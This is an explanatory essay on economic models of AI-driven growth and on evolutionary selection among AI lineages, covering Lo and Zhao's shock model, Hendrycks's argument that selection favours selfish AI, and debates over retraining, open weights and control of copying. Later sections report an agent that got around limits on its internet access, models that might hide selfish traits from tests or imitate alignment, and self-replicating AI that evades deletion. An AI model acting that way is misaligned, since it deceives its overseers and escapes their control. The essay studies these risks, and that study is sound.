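Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where Q is AI compute and H is the compute equivalent of human labour, so the share shrinks towards zero as Q grows. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could do about 2 × 10²² operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ for a human brain, which puts eight billion people at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. If compute tripled every year and AI used it as efficiently as brains do, it would match human labour in roughly five to twelve years. Two years later, labour's share would be about a tenth. Diverting spending from other uses could hardly support tripling for that long on its own.

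Restrepo also lets computers do research. Output then grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate for the American economy that corresponds to a 1/β of about 0.32, so output would grow about a third faster than compute. Restrepo concludes that growth would not explode unless compute did. But he takes the growth of compute as given, whereas in practice companies buy compute with the output it helps to produce.

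### Could the economy grow by 30 percent a year?

Erdil and Besiroglu study this loop between output and AI workers. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous peak, and give three arguments for it.

Karnofsky argues that more AI workers would have more ideas, and so produce enough to pay for still more workers. Growth would then accelerate even if doubling all the physical inputs didn't quite double output.

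Another needs no new ideas, only cheap AI workers. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent if the cost of an AI worker, c, satisfies

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is again the share of output invested. If AI needed as much computation as a middling estimate for the brain, a worker would cost about $15,000 in chips and power, and investing 20 percent of output would be enough. With a brain estimate ten times higher, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything. If computing prices kept halving every two and a half years, they would make up that difference in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

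The third argument applies even if AI can't do some tasks. If AI took over 90 percent of tasks and people moved to the remaining 10 percent, output could rise a hundredfold under moderate assumptions about how much the tasks depend on one another. At 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 18 years, so growth would be explosive only if the change happened faster than that.

They then consider nine objections. They judge five of them unlikely to prevent explosive growth:

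- regulation;
- shortages of inputs such as land and energy;
- slow automation;
- AI that is too unreliable to use;
- official statistics that miss the growth.

They consider the other four very unlikely to prevent it: harder research, a preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and the ultimate limits of physics. They note, for example, that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land.

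Explosive growth could be unlikely even if no single obstacle is likely to prevent it. If each of the first five obstacles had a one-in-five chance of preventing it, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one did so would be 67 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chances aren't independent, because AI good enough to overcome one obstacle would probably overcome others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all jobs.

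*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, gives a much lower projection, based on 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. When AI only assists people in the simulations, the economy grows by 2.0 percent a year. When agents can replace workers and researchers, it grows by a mean of 5.8 percent a year and a median of 4.6 percent.

By 2045 the economy with agents is on average about 3.6 times as large as the one without. A few extreme runs account for much of that difference. At the median growth rate of 4.6 percent, the economy would be only about two-thirds larger than at 2.0 percent.

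Sytsma's economies invest between 20 and 30 percent of output in ordinary capital and at most 10 percent in compute, while Binder's fastest-growing economy puts its output into more machinery, factories and energy. Sytsma also lets the number of agents per unit of compute vary by a factor of a thousand, which affects his results more than anything else. He doesn't model energy shortages explicitly, and he assumes that AI is safe and the transition goes smoothly, so some of his choices make growth faster than it would really be. His figures are a reasonable guide to a world that adopts agents but keeps consuming as it does now. If owners reinvested most of what robots produced, growth could be far faster than in his median case.

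### Outgrowing the world without conquest

The settler population of North America grew quickly partly because settlers took other people's land. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a country might come to dominate the world economy without taking anything from others.

His argument starts from accelerating growth. He uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k × Y₀ × t)

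in which a country's growth rate is k times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. The larger one starts by growing at 6 percent a year and the smaller at 4 percent.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
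| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output shortly afterwards, so it can describe only a limited period. If growth stopped accelerating early, the lead would stop widening too. In Binder's economy, which doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start stays at four times its rival's output.

Trade is also a problem for the argument, because countries that trade freely behave more like one large economy. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade with one another. Davidson thinks it would need more than half. The United States has about 25 percent on its own and more than half with its allies. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 percent.

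No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade could sharply reduce output for a time. Davidson replies that a country whose economy doubled every year would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

He finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They could hire its AI, steal its designs or take its robots apart. If American AI companies competed for customers, they would sell their services to German factories, and many of the first self-reproducing robots would be in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese rivals. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that leaks would become rarer once AI had replaced the staff who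 knew the secrets, though customers could still take robots apart.

Allies might also worry about being outgrown later themselves. If 51 people out of 100 could join together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could hold the group together.

He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their restrictions on chip exports. A leader could also make its position permanent by claiming energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth.

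A country could also gain on its rivals by consuming less, like the thrifty clan in Hanson's economy, even without accelerating growth or secret technology. Suppose two countries use the same kind of machine, with A at 1 and d at 0.1. One reinvests half its output and the other 80 percent, so they grow at 0.4 and 0.7 a year. If the thriftier country started with 1 percent of their combined machines, it would reach half in about 15 years. Faster growth would again favour the expansionist lineage. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in this kind of growth. One possible reason is that they can more easily make their people consume less.

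Davidson considers whether a single company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which might last only months. If it bought $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before rivals caught up, that capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He originally thought such fast growth was unlikely soon after AI reached human level, but later added that it would be more plausible if AI had first improved itself well beyond that level.

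## A model of AI lineages competing for hardware: Lo and Zhao, 2026

A country that reinvests most of its output can outgrow its neighbours only if nothing destroys its machines along the way. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a November 2026 preprint, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT's Sloan School of Management add sudden disasters to a model of competing AI lineages to study when natural selection would favour behaviour that benefits people. They find that a lineage that puts everything into its own growth can lose to one that spends part of its resources on humans, because people are more likely to rescue the helpful lineage after a disaster.

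### Instances, lineages and cycles

An individual, or instance, in Lo and Zhao's model is the fixed amount of compute needed to run one copy of a reference AI model. A larger AI model counts as several instances, so population size measures hardware rather than the number of programs. Instances in a lineage share a policy, which is an inherited tendency to behave in a certain way. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao take to last between three months and a year. A human generation of 25 to 30 years therefore spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

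Each instance earns resources, such as revenue and attention, that support instances in the next cycle. Its yield, m, is the number of instances it can support this way in a normal cycle. At a yield of 1.5, 1,000 instances become 1,500.

Self-directed instances put all their resources into replication. Aligned instances give up a fraction c to provide a service to humans, such as public health work or the upkeep of infrastructure. If c is 0.4, a thousand aligned instances become only 900. A lineage's policy is the probability f that one of its instances takes the aligned action, so in a large lineage a share f of the instances are aligned in any cycle. ("Aligned" usually describes the goals of an AI system, but here it describes only behaviour.)

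A fully self-directed lineage is the model's closest equivalent to an expansionist one, because it puts the largest possible share of its resources into increasing its own numbers. This is an interpretation, since Lo and Zhao don't use the term "expansionist". Their self-directed instances need not seek territory or power, and the model doesn't require any AI system to want to multiply.

### Shocks and human help

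In every cycle, a shock hits all instances at once with probability p. It could be a fault in shared weights, a failure of the power or hardware supply, or a coordinated shutdown. Instances survive a shock only if someone or something restores them.

People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. At s = 1 only aligned instances get help, and at s = 0.5 both kinds get it equally often. Each instance that people help contributes h_H instances to the next cycle. The lineage's own means of repair, such as automatic backups, contribute another h_A for every instance, aligned or not.

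| Average number of instances in the next cycle | After a normal cycle | After a shock |
|---|---|---|
| For each self-directed instance | m | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |
| For each aligned instance | m × (1 − c) | s × h_H + h_A |

Aligned instances do worse in normal cycles and better in shocks.

### Why the highest average growth can lose

A population that grows by half and then loses half ends up with three-quarters of its original size, although the two changes average zero. Growth multiplies, so over many cycles a bad one does more damage than an equally large good one can repair. The average that predicts long-run growth is therefore the average of the logarithm,

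G = p × ln(growth factor in a shock) + (1 − p) × ln(growth factor in a normal cycle)

where a lineage's growth factor is the number of instances it has after the cycle divided by the number before. The logarithm of the ratio between two lineages changes, on average, by the difference between their values of G in each cycle. Lo and Zhao take this result from Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, who modelled how selection shapes a choice between two actions.

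The table compares three lineages when a shock occurs in a fifth of cycles. The other parameters are m = 1.5, c = 0.4, s = 0.95, h_H = 1 and h_A = 0.1.

| Lineage | Normal cycle | Shock | Ordinary average | G | Size after ten cycles with two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | 1.50 | 0.15 | 1.23 | −0.055 | 0.58 |
| 37% aligned | 1.28 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.051 | 1.66 |
| All aligned | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.93 | −0.075 | 0.47 |

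The self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal cycles and has the highest arithmetic average growth, but it shrinks by more than 40 percent over ten typical cycles because each shock leaves it with less than a sixth of its instances. The fully aligned lineage also shrinks because it gives away too much between shocks, and the mixed lineage is the only one that grows.

Biologists call this bet-hedging. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, they first proposed it to explain why some seeds of annual plants don't germinate. A plant whose seeds all sprouted in the same year could lose them all to a drought.

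*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that a high G is not quite the same as a good chance of survival. Lo and Zhao treat every lineage as indefinitely large, so it can't die out because a few instances have a run of bad luck. Their ranking is therefore most reliable for models that already have very many copies.

### How much alignment selection favours

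If people give help only after shocks, the value of f with the highest G is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with r = 2s − 1. The result counts as 0 if it is negative and as 1 if it is above 1. The quantity r is the difference between the chances that an aligned and a self-directed instance will get help.

The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance. It rises when shocks are more frequent and falls when serving humans takes more resources. Misdirected help reduces this value, because self-directed instances then get some of the protection without serving humans. A lineage's ability to repair itself reduces it further.

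| | Frequent shocks | Rare shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a shock, p | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cost of alignment, c | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of human help, s | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Self-repair relative to human help, h_A/h_H | 0.1 | 0 |
| Insurance value, p/c | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reduction for misdirected help | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Reduction for self-repair | 0.09 | 0 |
| Favoured aligned share, f* | 0.37 | 0 |

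With frequent shocks, the favoured share is 37 percent, as in the mixed lineage above. With rare shocks it is zero, even though the lineage depends completely on people and they get nine-tenths of their decisions right. Selection would favour some alignment only if their accuracy rose above about 91.3 percent. Even perfect accuracy would raise the share only to a tenth, because the share can never exceed p/c.

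Helping humanity in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals. If aligned instances make people richer and people then buy more chips for everyone, self-directed rivals gain just as much without having helped. Alignment can spread only through help that goes mainly to the aligned instances.

People could also reward aligned instances between shocks. If the reward raises each recipient's normal yield by a fraction B, selection favours full alignment once r × B is at least c. In the example with frequent shocks, B would have to be about 0.44. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that selection favours helping a relative when the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost.

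Penalties are harder to get right. Suppose people restrict the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed, but misjudge one in ten. Real alignment reduces an instance's yield by 10 percent, convincingly imitating alignment reduces it by 15 percent, and copying itself outside human control reduces it by 20 percent. With no shocks, Lo and Zhao calculate that real alignment spreads fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an instance's offspring. With a weaker penalty, self-directed instances spread faster than aligned ones. A stronger penalty removes so many offspring of misjudged aligned instances that imitators spread faster instead.

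### How quickly selection acts

The mixed lineage in the example has an advantage of about 0.106 per cycle over the self-directed one. If it starts at 1/99 the size, it needs about 43 cycles to catch up (the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by 0.106). That would be 11 years with three-month cycles and 43 years with one-year cycles. Lo and Zhao prove that the expected time is at least as long as this calculation gives.

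A shock can decide the contest much sooner. In one simulation, Lo and Zhao started six equally large lineages with different policies, perfectly directed human help and no self-repair. The self-directed lineage doubled in every normal cycle and gained about 5 percent a cycle on the half-aligned one, until the first shock wiped it out. With the simulation's 5 percent chance of a shock each cycle, a self-directed lineage has about a one-in-three chance of surviving twenty cycles. If it does, it will be nearly three times as large as the half-aligned lineage, but the next shock will destroy it.

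Selection separates similar policies much more slowly. In the example with frequent shocks, a lineage with 30 percent of its instances aligned falls behind the best one by only 0.2 percent a cycle, so the ratio between them would take more than 300 cycles to double.

Lo and Zhao simulated 40 cycles in which people favoured aligned systems, after which people stopped controlling which systems replicated. Selection then favoured aligned shares of 48, 20 and 38 percent in their three cases. With 50 AI generations to a human one, the aligned share still averaged at least 87 percent over the next human generation. The median time to come within 5 percentage points of the favoured shares was 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years at half a year per cycle. A custom would have needed about as long to spread among New Guinea clans. People could therefore see AI systems behave well for decades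 after selection had begun to favour a lower aligned share.

Developers can retrain a model instead of waiting for selection. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares lineages that change only by selection with lineages that also learn and pass on what they have learned. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the favoured type is rare at the start. If training closed a tenth of the gap between current and favoured behaviour in each cycle, the gap would halve in about seven cycles, however rare the favoured type was. But if developers test their systems against the wrong target, searching more only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

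### Lineages that can repair themselves

Shocks restrain self-directed lineages only while those lineages need people to restore them. Lo and Zhao examine a lineage that can spend resources on its own repair systems as well as on services to humans. Both kinds of spending slow its growth in normal cycles and protect it in a shock.

In the example with frequent shocks, each unit of yield spent on humans produces r × h_H/c, or 2.25, units of restoration in a shock. If a unit spent on backups and spare power produced 2, selection would favour spending only on humans, whereas at 2.5 it would favour spending nothing on them. Lo and Zhao prove that the switch is abrupt, with a mixture of the two favoured only at exactly 2.25. The favoured lineage gives up about 18 percent of its yield for protection both just before and just after the switch, so that whole share moves from humans to backups and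 spare power.

Better backup technology could therefore make no difference for a long time and then suddenly end the service to humans. If self-repair takes no resources from the lineage, alignment instead declines gradually and, in the same example, disappears when h_A reaches about half of h_H.

### Dilution as AI numbers grow

Human help can also become less valuable simply because more instances share it. If the total help that people can give after a shock is fixed, doubling the number of instances halves h_H and leaves h_A unchanged. The table shows this effect in the example with frequent shocks.

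| Number of instances compared with the start | h_A/h_H | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 5.1 or more | 0.51 or more | 0% |

This could happen without any improvement in technology. If AI numbers grew 4.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity to run agents recently did, the favoured share would reach zero in about 13 months. Actual systems' behaviour would lag behind, for the reasons given above.

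Whether alignment can come back depends on how well the AI population grows with no human help at all. Lo and Zhao define its growth rate in that case as

p × ln(h_A) + (1 − p) × ln(m)

If this growth rate is positive, Lo and Zhao prove that AI numbers grow without limit and that the favoured share eventually stays at zero. If it is negative, numbers can't grow without limit, because the population tends to shrink once each instance's share of human help becomes negligible. Alignment may or may not return in that case. In one simulated run, it returned each time shocks had reduced AI numbers far enough. In the example, the growth rate is positive only if the yield exceeds about 1.78, so shocks would still limit the population at the yield of 1.5 used earlier.

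The result holds only if instances have to share the human help, as they do with staff time or replacement chips. A software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao leave h_H independent of the number of AIs for that kind of help.

### When both populations survive

Some alignment may not be enough to keep humans going. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

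γ + Λ × (f × b − (1 − f) × d)

where γ is the rate without AI, b the benefit from aligned activity and d the harm from self-directed activity. The multiplier Λ rises with the number of AI instances per person.

If Λ can rise without limit, humans need an aligned share above d/(b + d). When benefit and harm are equally strong, this threshold is 50 percent, so the 37 percent in the example falls short. If the benefit is twice as strong as the harm, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population shrinks towards zero when the favoured share is below the threshold and AI can outgrow humans without their help. When the favoured share is above the threshold, both populations keep growing.

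A lineage that can't repair itself is much less dangerous to humanity. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer instances, so shocks shrink the AI population and the harm it does. Under these assumptions, AI can't drive humans to extinction, though it may cause repeated declines in their numbers.

Chance matters more when AI can repair itself and a larger human population can give more help. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of shocks from one starting point. In 52 percent of them, the favoured share rose above the required share within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. One of the runs they illustrate had five shocks in the first human generation and ended well for people, while another had only one shock and ended badly. The more frequent failures in the first run slowed the AI population's growth, which gave humans time to become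 numerous enough for their help to be worth earning.

People also need a reason to keep checking which instances deserve help. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless humans as two hereditary types, and only the careful ones spend resources on checking. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful type dies out and alignment is lost. The free-rider problem is real, but heredity poorly describes how people handle it, since a government or an insurer can change its rules in a year.

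To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose. With no self-repair and no normal-time rewards, the favoured share was high enough for humans in only 2.4 percent of them. A reward of B = 0.2 raised this to 36.4 percent. Making shocks more frequent, help more accurate, alignment less burdensome and the required share lower together raised it to 99.7 percent. They warn that these fractions are not probabilities of real outcomes, since nobody knows which values are realistic.

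### The assumptions that matter most

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". They have no record of past events from which to estimate how often the shocks they describe occur. They also don't model the production and institutions through which AI would affect the size of the human population, or AI systems that might foresee selection and act on it.

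The insurance argument depends on each instance choosing independently. Copies of one model start with the same dispositions, so they might all help or all refuse in the same cycle. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage whose instances always make the same choice gains nothing from mixing, and that selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example with frequent shocks, selection would favour none, and the 37 percent would disappear. An owner could avoid this by deliberately assigning different copies to different work.

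The model also has no limit on hardware. Every self-directed instance in a normal cycle yields m new ones, however many already exist. Adding a limit would greatly change the results about unlimited growth, but would have less effect on competition between lineages. If a shortage of chips lowers every lineage's yield by the same proportion, their relative shares don't change, and m doesn't appear in the formula for the favoured share. But if chips ran out when AI numbers had only tripled, dilution in the example would stop once the aligned share had fallen to about 19 percent.

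Scarce hardware would also change the effect of shocks. In the paper's model, a shock hits every lineage in the same cycle, but a fault in one company's AI would leave its rivals unaffected. Those rivals could load their own AIs onto the idle chips the same day, which might leave no hardware for the failed lineage even if people wanted to restore it. Failures shared by all copies in a lineage would then be an even stronger check on one that had grown fast by sacrificing reliability.

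The most important assumption is that the resources an instance earns are used to make more copies of the same lineage. Today they go to the instance's owner, who can use them for more copies of the same model, a successor with different behaviour or something else.

Suppose an owner spends 60 percent of a model's earnings on running more of it and the rest on other projects. A yield of 1.5 becomes 0.9, so the lineage shrinks in every normal cycle even though it is profitable. If owners treat all policies this way, the favoured aligned share stays the same, but they have good reason to treat policies differently. If customers pay extra for a model that serves the public, the owner's decision to run more of it works like the reward B. If the service brings in no money, the owner sees a policy that uses up 40 percent of the yield and can train it out of the next version, perhaps years before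 a shock would have revealed its value.

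## Who decides which AI is copied: owners, buyers and law

An owner who can train a trait out of the next version of a model has far more control over the model's lineage than any ruler had over a people. Millions of households decided how many children to have, and governments could change their decisions only slowly. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, but its population was so young that it kept growing until 2021, from about 1 billion to 1.4 billion.

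A few companies decide which AI models to offer, and their customers decide how many copies of each run by choosing which to pay for. Cheap copying could help expansionist lineages if competition pushes companies and customers into choosing them, as some researchers expect.

### Natural selection among AI models

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known case for this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions for natural selection set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. None of them requires genes or living things, so they can apply to languages, car designs or software.

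| Condition | Meaning | How AI models meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals differ in their traits | Companies build different models and adapt them to different jobs |
| Retention | Each generation resembles the one before | Developers start from earlier models or reuse their data and designs |
| Differential fitness | Some variants spread faster than others | Customers run more copies of the models they prefer |

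These conditions imply only that some traits will spread at the expense of others. Hendrycks argues that the traits that spread will mostly be selfish, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can, and can sometimes make more money by breaking the law. They will tend to earn more, so the rival can run more of them.

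An AI system is also more likely to be kept if it is hard to switch off. A company that has built one system into its daily operations and can easily do without another will scrap the second. Hendrycks also thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could read the rules inside Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but companies later moved to neural networks that nobody fully understands because they performed better.

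But his definition of selfishness is broad enough to cover an AI that puts people out of work even if it has no concept of a person. A model that spreads because it does useful work cheaply is selfish in this sense, but it is very different from a model that resists being switched off.

### Breeding and retraining

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI models may meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from mating. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, current AI models are domesticated too. GPT-5, for example, came from OpenAI's decision to build it, not from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

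Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. His conditions for it cover deliberate breeding as well as blind selection in nature, but only blind selection typically produces selfishness. They add that domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, since breeders have bred some dogs to fight and an army could develop AI to kill.

An equation that George Price published in 1970, and that Hendrycks cites, helps to show how much the breeder matters. Let z be how strongly a model shows some trait, w the number of instances that replace each current instance after a year, and W the average of w. If retraining changes the trait by d between one version and the next, then

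change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

where Cov is the covariance and E the average over all current instances. The first term is the effect of copying, which is positive if models with more of the trait gain more copies. The other term is the effect of retraining.

Suppose two companies run a million instances each. One company's model ignores its instructions in 10 percent of tasks and the other's in 2 percent. In a year, the number of instances of the less obedient model grows fourfold and that of the other grows threefold, about as fast as OpenAI's compute and the world's grew in 2025.

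| What happens during the year | Average share of tasks in which instances ignore instructions |
|---|---|
| Before the year starts | 6.0% |
| Copying, with no retraining | 6.6% |
| Copying, and retraining halves both rates | 3.3% |
| Copying, and retraining raises both rates by half | 9.9% |

In this example, retraining has nearly six times the effect of copying, whichever direction the developers push. This ratio depends on the invented rates, but companies do retrain their models at least yearly, while even a fast-growing company takes many years to displace its rivals.

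In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, in which variation has to pass to the next generation without "developmental bias". Deliberate retraining is such a bias. This doesn't refute him, because he presents the stricter conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, but it means that nobody can predict the traits of future models from copying alone, and that what developers want matters more.

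### When the breeders compete

Hendrycks answered this in the same appendix, before Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper. He argues that people who choose between AI models are themselves competing, so they mostly choose whatever keeps them in business. If one company trains an obedient but less profitable model, another can build a less scrupulous one and take its customers. He concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", even though people make every decision.

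War would increase the pressure. In his example, a government that is certain to lose a war unless it gives its AI weapons more freedom might well do so, even though it expects a 10 percent chance of losing control.

This is his strongest argument, because it explains why retraining might push in the wrong direction. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it, and a bad accident can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation.

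The comparison with airlines works only if customers can see the danger. Airline customers hear about crashes, but a company may never learn that its agent misled a supplier, and may not mind if the supplier bears the loss. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its workings are obscure. They point out that breeders managed without knowing about DNA, although their crops sometimes turned poisonous.

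This obscurity matters because developers have to judge a complex model by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Reply to Boudry*, 2026). If a model fails badly once in a million sessions, a test of 100,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure. But if 33 million agents, the low estimate for the chips of 2025 to 2027, each ran one session a day, about 33 sessions would fail this way every day.

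A model might also hide its selfish traits during testing. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish model that understood its situation would do this, but say the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and correcting it. Their point about where selfishness comes from is fair, but selfishness that first appeared by accident in training would be just as dangerous.

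Competition probably favours good behaviour that customers can check, but does much less to prevent harm that they can't see or that falls on someone else. It also favours companies that spend most of their income on chips. The drive to expand comes from these companies, and their models need not have a stronger tendency to multiply than their rivals' models.

### Retirements and pauses

AI companies routinely publish the date they will stop running an old model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers within days after users objected. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date.

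The GPT-4o case fits both views. Hendrycks had predicted that people would grow attached to charming AI systems and protest plans to remove them, and protests did get GPT-4o restored to ChatGPT for another six months. But OpenAI decided when to bring the model back and when to retire it, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a much broader stop. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause its other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with inference that used tools. Inference means running a trained model, so on its face the announcement covered working agents as well as new versions. Most press reports, however, treated it as a pause in training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was also temporarily suspended in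 2026.

A company that makes such a decision can shrink its fleet of agents in a day, whereas the number of Spartan citizens fell over a century. The company keeps the chips and weights, so it can restart the agents just as quickly.

OpenAI's pause is evidence that companies still have some choice despite competition. It is weaker evidence that their choices will keep AI safe, because OpenAI paused only after an agent had broken its limits. A longer pause would test Hendrycks's argument better, since customers might move to rivals, who would then have more money for chips.

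### Models that anyone can copy

None of this works for a model whose weights are free to download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its developer can stop offering it, but can't delete the files that other people have saved. Anyone with suitable hardware can run as many copies as will fit, and can retrain the model to remove the developer's restrictions. Chips still limit the number of copies, but no single owner decides how many chips to use.

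In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and choose what to select for, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think current methods are moving towards an ecosystem, partly because many users and competitors copy open models and change them for their own purposes. Even if the original developer wants an obedient model, someone else may select for one that keeps people hooked or gets past spam filters.

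Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many separate people is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers bred medieval crops with no central plan. He argues that if users all want different things, their models are less likely to become selfish in the same way, just as dog breeders produced many kinds of dog. If a criminal trains a model to deceive people, the harm comes from what the criminal wants, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive for profit.

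He is right that selection by many human users isn't blind, but their diversity offers less protection than he suggests. The users with the most money and chips can run the most copies, so a few profitable uses could account for most instances of an open model. Users with different aims could also favor the same trait, since fraudsters, spammers and spies could all find a hard-to-detect model useful.

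An open model that began to copy itself without anyone's permission would be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense. It would have to pay for hardware or break into it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that they are getting better at the kinds of tasks self-replication requires. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves, and argue that this makes uncontrolled evolution possible even though evolution did not produce the ability.

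Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating AI, but expects some to escape eventually, by accident or through malicious release. He agrees with the three researchers that such AI would be hard to eliminate, because any copies that survived a deletion attempt would be the ones best at avoiding deletion. Similarly, the bacteria that survive antibiotics tend to be the most resistant ones.

But he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without bringing down the world's computers, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges one major exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction, but thinks feral AI would face well-behaved AI as capable as itself. That seems reasonable as long as the well-behaved systems have far more chips. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits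 people bred into them, so an escaped model might stay fairly docile for a while, at least if nobody had retrained it.

### Controlling copies from the centre

Szathmáry and his co-authors want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They argue that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty when the worst outcome could be the collapse of society.

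In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators couldn't apply such a rule yet, because nobody has defined when an AI system has become able to evolve. Copying includes both a company starting a thousand more sessions of the same model and an agent installing itself on a stranger's server. Rana and Singh propose assessing the whole system around a model, including whether it can replicate and pass on changes, and suggest measurable thresholds for when controls should apply.

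The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument for central control in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined minds that could copy themselves freely. Some spent everything on growth, while others spent part of what they had on art, friendship and play. The first group would gradually take over, like the more fertile farmers in the valley of the first section. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent this. It could, for example, tax the minds that only multiplied and give the money to the rest.

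Hanson also thought limits on copying would need strong coordination between all countries. But an authority strong enough to enforce limits everywhere would have no rival to stop it if it chose badly or the wrong people took control of it. For a very long time, it could decide which lineages were allowed to grow, and it might well favour its own.

### Votes and legal freedoms for digital minds

Carl Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) considers AI systems whose interests matter morally. If such minds had the rights people have now, it would be hard to allow both free reproduction and equal votes, because whoever made the most copies could win every election.

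Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and gives the vote to a million digital minds. If the digital minds doubled in number every five and a half months, as the capacity to run agents recently did, they would outnumber the human voters in about three years. Settlers in North America also used their numbers to take control, but their population took generations to grow.

A law could avoid this by limiting how many copies a mind may make, or by making all copies of one mind share a single vote. Free copying would also overwhelm a guaranteed income, since every copy would have a claim to it.

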